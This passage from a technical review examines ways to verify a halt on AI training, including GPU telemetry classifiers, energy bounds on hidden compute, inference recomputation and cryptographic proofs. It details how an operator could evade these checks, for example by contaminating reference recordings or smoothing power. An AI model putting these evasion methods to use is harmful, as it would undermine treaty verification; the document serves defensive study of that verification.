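| Left out of development | What the test measures | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
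|---|---|---|---|
| Whole runs | Performance on repeats of familiar work | 98.2% accuracy | not reported |
| Whole models or programs | Performance on unfamiliar work | 97.6% accuracy (ordinary work only) | 97% accuracy |
| One type of GPU | Performance on unfamiliar hardware | 99.8–100% accuracy | one GPU only |
| One family of disguises | Detection of unfamiliar disguises | 43–100% of training | 48–100% of training |

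Unfamiliar disguises caused by far the largest losses in both studies, but neither study left out two factors, such as a model and a disguise, at once. A verifier may well face an unfamiliar model on a new type of chip with an unpublished disguise, and errors that are small separately could be large in combination. Gargiulo and Kulp's public recordings cover four disguises on each of 17 models, so anyone could easily close part of this gap by leaving out a model and a disguise together and measuring how far detection falls.

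After attackers exploited the classifier's treatment of memory use, Rahman and Tajdari added new memory measurements to it. They then obtained the figures of 43–87% by leaving each family of these attacks out of the development data in turn. The classifier had no examples of the family being tested, but its designers had chosen the measurements with such attacks in mind, so the detection rate for an entirely new attack could be lower.

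### Moving a tool to another type of chip

Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier fitted to one type of data-centre GPU was consistently more than 90% accurate on other data-centre GPUs, whereas classifiers fitted to a single type of consumer GPU were often less than 50% accurate.

A likely reason is that the same reading can mean different things on different chips. Six gigabytes of data fill the laptop card's memory, which may be a sign of training, but even a modest inference job can use more than that on an H200 with 141 GB. In the version of the classifier meant for practical use, the step that separates training from inference therefore uses only how the readings vary over time, not the absolute levels of power, memory use or clock speed.

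Fitting the classifier to the eight other GPU types solved most of the problem. The lowest accuracy was 99.8%, on the B200. For the laptop card, a classifier developed on some of the card's own runs was 95.1% accurate on the rest, while one developed on the eight other types was 100% accurate. Variety in the development data seems to have mattered more than a close match to the monitored chip.

This is encouraging for a treaty because a verifier could prepare a tool before a new chip arrives. It would also take little compute, since the whole collection took an average of 13 GPU-hours per GPU type. However, many of the same programs ran on several types of GPU, so the test shows how the classifier handles new hardware running mostly familiar work.

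Rahman and Tajdari list AMD and Huawei GPUs and Google's and Amazon's custom chips as untested. An agreement that included the United States and China would have to cover most of these chips. For supply current, the evidence comes from only one GPU model, the H200. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a single H200, and Kimpson used the same model.

### Estimating the size of a run

A halt that permits small training runs also requires estimates of their size. One approach starts from energy:

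operations ≈ (energy above idle − energy for moving data − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per operation

In *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a research fellow at the University of Chicago ran 21 small training jobs with known operation counts on a small single-board computer. The fellow used 14 of the jobs to set the constants in a formula, then used the formula to predict the operation counts of the other seven. Across 200 random divisions of the jobs, the average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the divisions at least one prediction was off by more than 10%. Each new type of hardware would need its own constants.

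An error of 5% or even 10% would be good enough for most treaty purposes. But all the jobs used the same number format, and none tried to mislead the estimator. These limits matter because the energy per operation can vary widely between jobs. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on an A100 with 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, but the energy varied by a factor of two even within the 16-bit format.

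An operator who controls these choices can fit more operations into the same energy. Kimpson and colleagues calculated a theoretical worst case and also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the machine's declared capacity while using the same energy as honest work. At that rate, a cluster could complete a hidden 10^26 run in about two and a half times as long as the run would take at its full declared capacity. An energy-based estimate can therefore check an honest declaration, but it can seriously underestimate the work of an operator who is trying to hide some of it.

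Counters inside the chip give a more direct estimate. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Nvidia uses on its own clusters. It calculates the share of the chip's peak rate in use by multiplying the fraction of time the chip's matrix units are busy by the ratio of the current clock speed to the maximum. Multiplying that share by the peak rate, the running time and the number of chips gives the total number of operations.

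In controlled tests on two types of chip, this method was accurate to within two percentage points after a correction for padding, the zeros a chip adds to fill incomplete blocks of numbers. Padding makes the chip perform more operations than the calculation requires. Across 608 real training jobs, the method's results correlated at 0.78 with the figures from the jobs' own software. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in those figures. In one job on 288 GPUs, the software miscounted the model's operations and reported 54% of peak capacity, while the counters showed 26%.

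An honest operator can therefore declare a run at twice its true size, and the opposite mistake could make a prohibited run look permitted. Counters would help find such mistakes, but they do not show the number format. An A100's peak rate is twice as high with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers, so the verifier would have to establish the format another way. The counter readings also come from the operator's own equipment, so the estimate is only as reliable as that equipment.

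### When the verifier cannot trust the readings

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings. They list three protections this would require: a way of reading the chip that the operator cannot alter, signed messages that prevent the replay of old readings, and a secure start-up procedure for the monitoring software.

An outside meter can check part of the telemetry. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with a smart plug's reading at the wall. In ordinary work, the wall reading rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported. The plug also measured power use that the GPU readings missed when four of the disguises made the CPU work hard. The rest of the machine then drew 180–230 watts instead of the usual 68–80.

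An operator who reported much less power than the chip was drawing would therefore risk being caught. This check would not catch an operator who reported power accurately but falsified memory use or temperature.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, use no reported readings. They assume the operator may have altered both the host computer and the chip's built-in software. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle containing a fresh random number, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance, then checks the answer and how long the chip took. A chip that is busy with other work answers more slowly.

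Researchers have tested three kinds of puzzle, each of which loads a different part of the chip. One is a memory-intensive search for a number that meets a random target. Another is a long chain of calculations that the chip has to perform in order, and the third is matrix multiplication of the kind used in AI work. In tests on a T4 (an older data-centre chip) and an H100, running a language model on the same chip delayed the puzzle answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. But the puzzles have to run continuously, which raises power use and slows the permitted work.

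A fourth test imposes almost no such burden. The verifier fills most of the chip's memory with random data, 60 GB in the H100 experiments, and at unpredictable moments requests a calculation that needs this data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection, which delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds in the experiments. The delay was clearly visible when a model with 72 billion weights forced some of the data out of memory.

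The memory test limits what the chip can do, but it does not identify training. On an H100 with 80 GB of memory, 20 GB would remain free. That is enough for about 10 billion weights in 16-bit inference, but only about 1.25 billion in a common training set-up, before counting intermediate results. An operator could still divide a large model among many chips, and a thousand of them would have room for more than a trillion weights. The test also reduces the memory available for permitted inference by the same amount.

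Monfared and colleagues ran all these tests alongside inference, not training, and did not measure false-alarm or detection rates. A late answer shows the chip was busy, but not what it was doing. Their methods also cannot rule out that another GPU of the same model supplied the answer, so a verifier would need a reliable inventory of the operator's chips. The approach seems best suited to chips that a state has promised to leave idle, because any heavy use would break the promise.

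### Unfamiliar work and larger clusters

Even with trustworthy readings, a classifier may fail on workloads that its developers did not record. All the inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's collection was prompt processing, with no token generation. Its batches were the same size as in training, so the two workloads differed only in the backward pass and the weight update, which made the comparison demanding. Rahman and Tajdari included ordinary language-model inference, but no service that handled many users at once.

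Kimpson's experiments show how much such gaps can matter. Besides testing Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers, he repeated their design with 300 new recordings. His classifier scored 0.933, close to their 0.955, on a measure that gives training, inference and non-AI work equal weight. He then applied this classifier to other workloads he had recorded on the same GPU with the same probe. It flagged all of the permitted prompt processing as training, and it detected training in only 0.6% of the windows in one run where training was hidden alongside inference.

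Since the chip and the probe were the same, the failure must have come from differences between the workloads or between the recording sessions. The original finding was reproducible, but it did not extend to somewhat different work. When Kimpson added his own prompt processing to a classifier's development data, the share of that processing the classifier flagged as training fell to 4%. A verifier should therefore record the permitted work at each site before relying on a classifier there. Kimpson's signature check uses only recordings of permitted work.

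The evidence on scale covers at most the eight GPUs of a single server. Within that range, using more chips seems to help the verifier. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 99.6–100% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, even when they left the disguise out of the classifier's training data. It did worse on many single-GPU disguises. They attribute the better multi-GPU results to the distinctive traffic between the chips, and expect training on larger clusters to remain easy to recognise.

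That expectation is plausible, but it rests on only four families of disguise. None of the nine readings measures traffic on the direct links between GPUs, so the classifier must have relied on indirect effects of that traffic, such as changes in power or memory use. These effects may not look the same in a larger system. Recordings from a single card don't help answer this, because they lack the gradient exchange whose rhythm Kimpson and colleagues look for. Large training runs also use many servers, connected by a network that is slower than the links inside each one, and none of these collections includes a run that used such a network.

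## Checking permitted work instead of recognising training

If a verifier has no recordings of large training runs, it can have the operator declare every permitted workload on its chips, then check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips do. Any other activity breaches the declaration, whether or not it looks like training.

The verifier has to establish that the declared work ran and that nothing else ran alongside it. It can determine whether the declared work ran by rerunning a sample of it or requiring a cryptographic proof. To rule out other work, it has to take a physical measurement of the chips, such as the current they draw.

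### A monitor fitted only to permitted work

Scher and Thiergart outlined a signature check in which inspectors with temporary access to the operator's hardware record its activity during permitted workloads, then watch for signals that differ from those recordings. Baker and colleagues suggested making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware. This keeps the operator away from them, but it works only if a workload produces the same signal on both sets of chips.

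Kimpson tested the version that uses the monitored chip itself. He clamped a probe to the supply cable of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current across 62 runs, at about 200,000 readings a second. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle.

His monitor is a one-class model, meaning that its developer gives it examples of only one class, here the declared work. It uses an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that split the recorded five-second windows at random until each is separated from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate than typical ones, so the average number of splits measures how unusual a new window is. The splits use 25 measurements of each window, adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp.

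About an hour of declared work was enough to fit the model. Kimpson then used another half-hour, recorded on a different day, to set the alarm threshold at the score that only 5% of the windows in that recording exceeded. Together, the two sets of recordings form the reference.

The reference included no training. Kimpson then scored training that ran openly, alternated with inference, ran beside it as a second process, or had altered timing or power use. The check flagged every window in which training ran beside inference, and at least 99.9% of windows for each other hiding method. On a separate test day, it flagged 0.6% of token-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

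Kimpson also ran the check continuously over the test day. The day contained 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds from the first training step, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson counted 47 of the episodes as detected but left them out of the delay because an alarm was already on when the training began. The monitor still detected all 188 episodes when he varied the threshold to flag anywhere from 1% to 10% of the threshold recordings.

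A banned run lasts for weeks, so detection within seconds is far faster than a halt needs. The margin between permitted work and hidden training matters more, and it was thin. Declared work scored from 0.39 to 0.68 and training from 0.66 to 0.71, with the threshold at 0.629. The ranges overlapped only because the first window of each token-generation run scored unusually high. The hidden run that came closest to declared work never scored below 0.658, but when Kimpson resampled the recordings that set the threshold, the threshold came out as high as 0.641.

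An operator who tuned hidden training to the monitor would therefore need to make only small changes to evade it. Kimpson did not test this, so the 99.9% applies only to hiding methods that nobody had adjusted to this check. His recordings also lack the form of LoRA that most often escaped the classifiers fitted to labelled training.

An alarm from the signature check means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, which is correct under an agreement that requires operators to declare everything. But an operator would also have to declare its hardware tests and maintenance jobs, or face an inquiry each time it ran one.

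### Loud and silent failures

The signature check's accuracy depends on its reference, and Kimpson tested it with several deliberately flawed ones. When he built the reference from token generation alone, the monitor still flagged all the training that ran alongside inference, but it also raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time. He calls this a loud failure because the verifier can tell that the monitor is useless, and can fix it by recording the missing workload. The check likewise flagged all prompt processing when the reference lacked it, but only one window in 170 once the fit included it.

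The same omission can cause a silent failure if it affects only half of the reference. Kimpson fitted the model only to token generation but included idle recordings when he set the threshold. The model had no examples of idling, so the idle windows scored as very unusual and pushed the threshold up to 0.786. That was high enough for hidden training to pass too, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes of it while raising no alarm on declared work. An inspector could cause this failure by accident, by forgetting one recording session.

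An operator can also cause a silent failure on purpose, by training while the inspectors record. Kimpson had set the threshold with 340 windows, or about 28 minutes of current. Adding 18 windows of training, a minute and a half, cut detection of one run hidden beside inference from 100% to zero. The threshold is the score that 5% of the windows exceed. Once training makes up just over 5% of the windows (18 of 358), it can fill that 5% by itself, so the threshold rises to the training windows' scores. The higher threshold also flags less permitted work, so the failure doesn't show up as extra false alarms.

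This conflicts with the low false-alarm rates desirable in a treaty. By the same reasoning, a threshold that only 1% of the windows exceed could fail after about four windows of training, or 20 seconds. Inspectors therefore have to watch the recording more closely as the operator's protection against false alarms gets stricter.

Including training in the recordings used for the fit weakens the check in a different way, because the model is then fitted to count training as normal. When full fine-tuning made up 7% of the fitting data, the check no longer flagged any full fine-tuning. Typical detection of the run hidden beside inference fell to zero only when training made up 60% of the fitting data.

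Positive controls reveal some of these faults and miss others.

| Fault in the reference | Effect on detection | Alarms on permitted work | Control using openly run training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Finds all 188 episodes | One in 8.8 hours | Monitor flags 100% |
| Idle and prompt processing missing throughout | Still flags training beside inference | Almost constant when idle | Unnecessary, because the fault is obvious |
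| Idle included for the threshold but not the fit | Misses all 188 episodes | None | Monitor flags 0.17%, which reveals the fault |
| 18 training windows included for the threshold | Misses one hidden run completely | Fewer than before | Monitor flags over 99%, so the fault stays hidden |

Openly run training scores higher than training that shares the chip with inference. If the monitor's threshold has risen slightly, it can fall between the two scores, so the monitor detects the openly run control but misses the hidden run. The verifier therefore needs some controls in which training runs alongside inference. These can be small runs on single chips, which almost any halt would permit.

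Preventing contamination is better than detecting it afterwards. Inspectors could load the software themselves and run the declared workloads on the operator's chips, so that no other work could run. They could also calculate a threshold for each recording session and compare the thresholds. Resampling Kimpson's honest recordings gave thresholds between 0.545 and 0.641, while the threshold from contaminated recordings must have been above 0.658 to miss every window of the hidden run. A value that high would be a warning sign, although two calibration runs are too few to establish what is normal.

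A larger uncertainty is how well the check would work on a real service. Kimpson declared one model in three states, but a commercial site may run dozens of models for users whose demands change by the hour. Each workload added to the reference widens the range of signals that pass, so hidden training may be more likely to pass too. Operators could measure much of this with permitted work. They could record an increasing number of workloads, count how often the monitor flags one left out of the reference, and then rescore recordings of small training runs against the enlarged reference.

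### Recomputing a sample of the outputs

A verifier can check inference by recomputation, using a network tap that copies every prompt entering a site and every response leaving it. The operator logs which model produced each response and the random numbers used to choose its tokens, so the verifier can rerun a random sample of the prompts and compare the new tokens with the recorded ones.

If 1% of the responses did not come from the declared computation, 299 random checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one, by the same arithmetic as for a blind trial. This holds whether the site sent a million responses that day or a billion. Because the verifier draws the sample after the responses are sent, the operator cannot prepare for it, so each further day of checking raises the chance of detection.

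However, honest reruns do not always match. GPUs round their results, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the number of requests a server handles together. A tiny difference can change which of two likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the response then diverges. Software can prevent this by fixing the order of the additions. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, lost about 20% of its throughput by doing this, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has since reported minimal overhead with its own version.

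Without such software, the verifier has to accept near-matches, and an operator could use that tolerance to hide data in ordinary-looking responses. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes recomputation strict enough to leave less than 0.01% of the outgoing capacity for hidden data. This is meant to stop a site that declares only inference from supplying answers to a secret reinforcement-learning run elsewhere.

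Suppose a site sends out 10 million tokens a second, at four bytes each. Limiting hidden data to 0.01% of that output would allow 4,000 bytes a second, or 1,000 tokens. Exporting a billion tokens of answers would then take nearly 12 days, instead of 100 seconds at the full rate. Sending the 200 gigabytes of a single gradient exchange for a model with 100 billion weights would take about 19 months.

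Testers can measure almost everything about this method without training anything. They can swap the declared model for a smaller one, change the number format or alter a few tokens, then count how many of the substitutions the verifier catches. They can measure the false-alarm rate by counting the mismatches it reports when the declaration is accurate. A red team can try to pass messages through the tap, which would show whether the 0.01% target is realistic. All of these tests use permitted inference, so testers could run them on the largest clusters in service.

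But recomputation only checks work that produces an output at the tap. In Kimpson's experiments, training could run beside inference on the same GPU, using capacity that inference left spare. Every declared response would still be genuine, so every rerun would match. The tap would make it hard to send the trained weights out over the network, but it would not reveal the training.

The same proposal would therefore also wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, to erase new weights before the operator could move them to other servers. According to the proposal, any one of its measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and developing a way round them would take at least a year. The one-year figure is a guess that excludes rapid research by AI systems, which is a considerable limitation. Frequent wiping looks far from ready. In an initial test by Amodo Design,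 provably wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping bulk storage outside the racks might avoid much of that problem, and engineers could also test such a design during ordinary inference.

### Proving which model produced a response

A cryptographic proof can remove the need for the trusted data centre that recomputation requires. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The operator first publishes a commitment, a small file that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For any later response, the operator can produce a proof that the response came from this model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

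The commitment also helps enforce a halt. If states agree on a list of permitted models and record a commitment for each, an operator cannot answer a checked request with a newly trained model, because the proof would fail. The proof is also "zero-knowledge", meaning it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim. This matters for closed models. *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system without that property and estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a model's weights. At 299 checks a day, that would take about 67 days.

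Proof systems have improved quickly. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the earlier system ZKML took about an hour on 128 virtual processor cores to prove a computation by a GPT-2 model with 81 million weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. It proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads.

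Proving still took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model with standard software, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A service running on 1,000 GPUs would need at least 72,000 more to prove every response.

Checking a random sample takes far fewer proofs than proving every response. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 299 responses of 1,024 tokens in about 46 minutes, enough for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of responses. The operator has to commit to all its responses before the verifier chooses which ones to check; otherwise the operator could run the declared model only for the chosen requests. *FlashProve-Next* uses this order. States that can agree on a trusted data centre could check more responses with the same amount of computation by rerunning them there, since proving one response in a thousand takes about as much computation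 as rerunning 7% of all responses.

A proof system is validated with a mathematical theorem instead of the measured detection rate used for a sensor. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a proof-checking language, to show that a reference verifier accepts only statements that the theorem covers. A faster verifier, meant for daily use, agreed with it on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Testers can also submit false claims, such as a response from a different model, and check that the verifier rejects them. Both kinds of test use only inference, and the theorem holds for each response regardless of the size of the cluster that produced it.

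The remaining difficulty is that a proof for one version of a model does not cover a service that runs another. *Sable* notes that FlashProve works from a third party's 4-bit version of Maverick's weights, whereas the cost comparison used a service running the model in an 8-bit format. An operator would have to serve exactly the version it proves, or wait for systems such as FlashProve-Next that aim to prove the ordinary floating-point calculation.

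An operator can also produce a valid proof while doing little computation. *FlashProve-Next* describes earlier work on "hollow" models, which look large but have many weights that are zero or follow a simple pattern. Such a model takes little compute to run, and its operator can truthfully prove that each response came from the committed weights. If the verifier assumes the operator used as many chip-hours as a real model of that size would need, the operator can use the spare hours for something else. States could avoid this by allowing only models whose weights they have examined, or by measuring how long a model takes to run on known hardware. Neither step would detect a second job running on the same chips.

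### The computation a power meter cannot exclude

Hidden work uses energy even if it never produces an output, so a verifier might try to add up the declared work and see whether the power bill matches. The bound on covert compute that Kimpson and colleagues derived starts from this sum. Over a given period, the energy at the meter is

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_hid × C_hid + E_0

where C_dec and C_hid are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_dec and r_hid are the average energies per operation, and E_0 is overhead such as idle power. The verifier knows C_dec from the declaration, but it knows r_dec and E_0 only within a range. It can object only if the total exceeds the most that honest work could have used:

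E ≤ r_dec,max × C_dec + E_0,max

The worst case for the verifier comes when the declared work and the overhead both use as little energy as possible and the hidden operations are the cheapest the chip can perform. Putting those values into the two formulas gives

C_hid ≤ [(r_dec,max − r_dec,min) × C_dec + (E_0,max − E_0,min)] ÷ r_hid,min

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If declared work takes up a share h of the machine's capacity, a share 1 − h remains, and on an A100 the use of 8-bit integers doubles the number of hidden operations that fit into it. Dividing both limits by the machine's capacity in the declared format gives β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter cannot exclude:

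β = the smaller of (s × h + b) and 2 × (1 − h)

Here s is the uncertainty in the energy of a declared operation divided by the minimum energy of a hidden one, and b is the corresponding term for overhead. For declared 16-bit work, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The minimum for a hidden operation was 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead could vary by 41.2 watts. These figures make s about 2.14 and b about 0.26. More declared work can hide more undeclared work but leaves less time to run it, so the worst case is where the two limits meet, at h = 0.42. There β is 1.16, above one because the hidden work can use the faster number format.

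The verifier can lower the bound by learning more or by assuming more about the hidden work. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it. As an illustration, the last column applies the single-chip bound to all 100,000 chips in a cluster.

| Added condition | Bound on hidden work, as a multiple of declared capacity | Time to hide 10^26 operations on 100,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
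| Verifier reads the power and confirms the declared number format | 1.16 | 32 days |
| Verifier reruns the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed and memory use | 0.34 | 3.6 months |
| Hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 | 17 months |
| The chip's overhead never falls to that of a cold, unused card | 0.059 | 21 months |

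The bound falls from 1.16 to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the clock speed, because a chip's energy use per operation changes with its speed and voltage. No verifier can currently observe the clock independently. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that without the clock speed, rerunning the declared work leaves the bound at about 1. The 0.34 figure also rests on the assumption that the verifier's chips and the operator's differ by only about 0.05 picojoules per operation. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, which supports the assumption for chips of the same type. Kimpson and colleagues consider a gap of 0.2 picojoules possible between chips from different makers, which would raise the bound to about 0.54.

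The fall to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what a cheat would want to compute. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which achieves nothing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured an 8-bit version of one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, processing real text. Its operations used at least 2.53 picojoules each, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. This is a more realistic figure for useful work, but the measurements cover two configurations of one layer and no training step, so a real training run might use less energy per operation.

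A simpler assumption, that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, lowers the first bound from 1.16 to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider pretraining with 8-bit integers unviable. The assumption is weaker for newer chips, which also support 8-bit floating-point formats that developers already use in training large models.

These bounds may overstate how much a cheat could hide, because a single job may not be able to combine all the most favourable conditions. The schedule run on real hardware hid 0.41 times the declared capacity, so the true limit for the first row is between 0.41 and 1.16. Even at 0.41, a meter with a checked declaration would be too weak on its own.

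Other simplifications favour the verifier. The experiments read energy from the chip's own counter. An outside meter would also pick up cooling and power-supply losses, which make the overhead more uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the formula to many chips, where an operator could divide the declared work however it liked. They also assume that the declared work ran. A hollow model would break that assumption by using less time and energy than declared, so a verifier has to establish how much time and energy the permitted models actually use before it can rely on the bound.

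Researchers can repeat all these measurements on a new chip without running any training, using only matrix multiplications, pieces of finished models and idle time. Better equipment would help most with measuring overhead, which accounts for about 70% of the final bound of 0.059. A trusted reading of overhead would reduce the bound to 0.030.

The bound uses only total energy, while the signature check uses the pattern of the current over time, so a hidden job that fits within the energy budget may still draw current in a different pattern from the declared work. Combining the two could be much stronger than using either alone, but an experiment would have to test them against an operator who tries to satisfy both at once. Such an experiment needs only a few chips.

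### Whether to verify inference first

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, reports growing interest in prioritising inference. One published plan, AI 2040, proposes verifying only inference at first and adding verified training later. Under an inference-only regime, monitored chips may run only permitted models. The alternative, training verification, would let some training continue and check that it stayed within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations.

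Most parts of the inference-first plan can be tested under the halt, which is the plan's strength. Testers are permitted to substitute models and falsify responses, so they can produce thousands of such cases on clusters of any size and measure how many the verifier catches. David (in Somerville) argues that readier tools would also make a treaty less costly and more likely.

Even a temporary obstacle can be worthwhile if it gives governments time to develop something better. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that its measures might take around a year to put in place. If operators then needed another year to find ways round them, governments would have had two years to work on a replacement, though both figures are guesses.

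Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. She does not consider it useless or propose rushing into training verification, which she calls arguably more demanding. Her definition of the inference-only approach includes measures to account for undeclared computation, and the evidence for those measures is the weakest part of the case for it. Recomputation and proofs can confirm declared responses almost as reliably as the verifier likes. Ruling out a second, undeclared job depends on a signature check tested on one GPU and an energy bound that is useful only under conditions no verifier can yet meet. Both methods still need testing against hidden training, so starting with inference reduces but does not remove the need for training examples.

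The choice also affects what a halt can permit. Many versions would allow fine-tuning or small training runs, for safety research or to keep products up to date. An inference-only regime has to treat all of these as violations or move them to separate sites with inspectors present. If states develop only inference verification, they will have no tested way to relax the halt later, and a government that expects to resume limited training may hesitate to join.

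These concerns affect how states divide their effort more than which data centres they reopen first. Sites that only run inference are the sensible place to start, because their operators can declare a short list of models and mistakes in checking declared work will show up in ordinary use. Work on measuring the size of training runs can proceed at the same time, using the small runs that the halt allows, and would also supply the positive controls that the inference-only monitors need.

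## Extending small results to large clusters

Researchers have so far tested training-detection tools on at most eight chips, whereas a halt would cover clusters about ten thousand times as large. Recomputing a random sample of responses extends easily to large clusters, but power and network measurements need more care. Both signals change as an operator adds chips, partly because of simple arithmetic that favours the verifier and partly because of equipment and software that only large sites have.

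### How power signals add up

A chip training alone doesn't pause to exchange gradients, so its power varies only slightly. Kimpson and colleagues measured a ripple of about 1.5 watts out of 370 on an A100. In a cluster, the chips wait for one another, and each one's power falls much further. Kimpson and colleagues use a drop of about 30% in their model, while *EasyRider* (2026), which presents a power supply for training racks, gives about 80% for an H100. On a 700-watt chip, those drops are 210 and 560 watts. The swing per chip is therefore more than a hundred times larger when many chips train together, and its size can't be predicted from a recording of a single chip.

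If N chips pause at the same moment, their swings add up to N times that of one chip. Fluctuations that are independent from chip to chip partly cancel, so their typical total grows only as √N. The ratio of the swing to the fluctuations therefore also grows as √N. In the table, the swing and the typical fluctuation both equal 1 for a single chip. The last column assumes instead that the fluctuations of any two chips have a correlation of 0.01.

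| Chips | Synchronised rhythm | Independent fluctuations | Ratio | Ratio with slightly correlated fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

A rhythm one-tenth the size of a chip's random fluctuations would be hard to see on one chip. If the fluctuations were independent across chips, the rhythm would be as large as the fluctuations in the combined signal from 100 chips, and ten times as large with 10,000 chips.

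The rule should also suppress a false signal that Kimpson and colleagues found on their A100. The card's power-management loop produces an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the load varies. Loops on separate cards should not be synchronized, so this oscillation should fade relative to the training signal as the cluster grows. Nobody has yet checked this on a cluster.

The evidence is better that the training rhythm adds up directly across chips. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. When one pretraining job occupies most of such a cluster, the chips' power swings combine into site-wide swings that can threaten grid stability. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses the same direct sum, multiplying 667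 watts per H100, including power-supply losses, by 100,000 to get 66.7 megawatts.

Chips do not pause at exactly the same moment, though. Ardestani and colleagues found that their power peaks differ by milliseconds even in synchronous pretraining. If the timing errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chips' combined power keeps a fraction exp(−2π²f²σ²) of a component that repeats f times a second. With σ at one millisecond, a component that repeats once a second is almost unchanged, one at 200 cycles a second keeps about 45% of its strength, and one at 1,000 is almost entirely lost. A classifier that relies on fast changes in a single chip's current, like that of Gargiulo and Kulp, therefore has to take its measurements near the chip rather than at a building's meter, and a large site would need many thousands of probes.

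The cadence may also slow in larger runs. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* reports measured swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. The slower swings fall outside the band that Kimpson and colleagues search, so their method could miss a large run even if its signal is strong.

### What breaks the rule

Shared equipment at large sites can make many chips fluctuate together. At Meta's site, software monitors each piece of power equipment and, when the load comes within 3% of the limit, gradually lowers the power of GPUs in the racks below it. Cooling and sudden changes in user demand can also affect thousands of chips at once. If the correlation between any two chips is ρ, the total fluctuation is √(N + N(N − 1)ρ) instead of √N. The ratio in the table then levels off near 1/√ρ, or 10 when ρ is 0.01, and adding chips no longer helps the verifier.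 Only correlated fluctuations near the training cadence matter, so slow changes in cooling may do little harm.

A meter may also cover several jobs. If n chips train together among N chips behind the meter, the ratio is about n/√N. In a building of 100,000 chips, a run on 10,000 chips still has a ratio of 32, but a run on 1,000 has a ratio of only 3. Permitted fine-tuning adds to the problem because its rhythm also grows with the number of chips it uses. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would pick up such rhythms too, and could not identify which run a rhythm belongs to or how large the run is.

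Power smoothing may be the most serious problem. Ardestani and colleagues tested software that gives the chips filler work during pauses in training. On a cluster covering a whole site, it completely removed the power pulses caused by training and reduced performance by less than 3%. Moving the meter closer to the chips can get around smoothing by a battery, but it does not help when the chips draw steady power. A fast probe beside each chip might still distinguish the filler work from training, but this needs testing.

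Operators have ordinary reasons to smooth the load. *EasyRider* reports that some data-centre projects have been refused because training could destabilise the grid, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes connection rules that limit oscillating demand. A small research cluster faces no such rules, so tests there may show a strong rhythm in power draw that large sites routinely remove. An agreement could require operators to switch smoothing off at inference sites, where it should be less necessary because independent fluctuations largely cancel.

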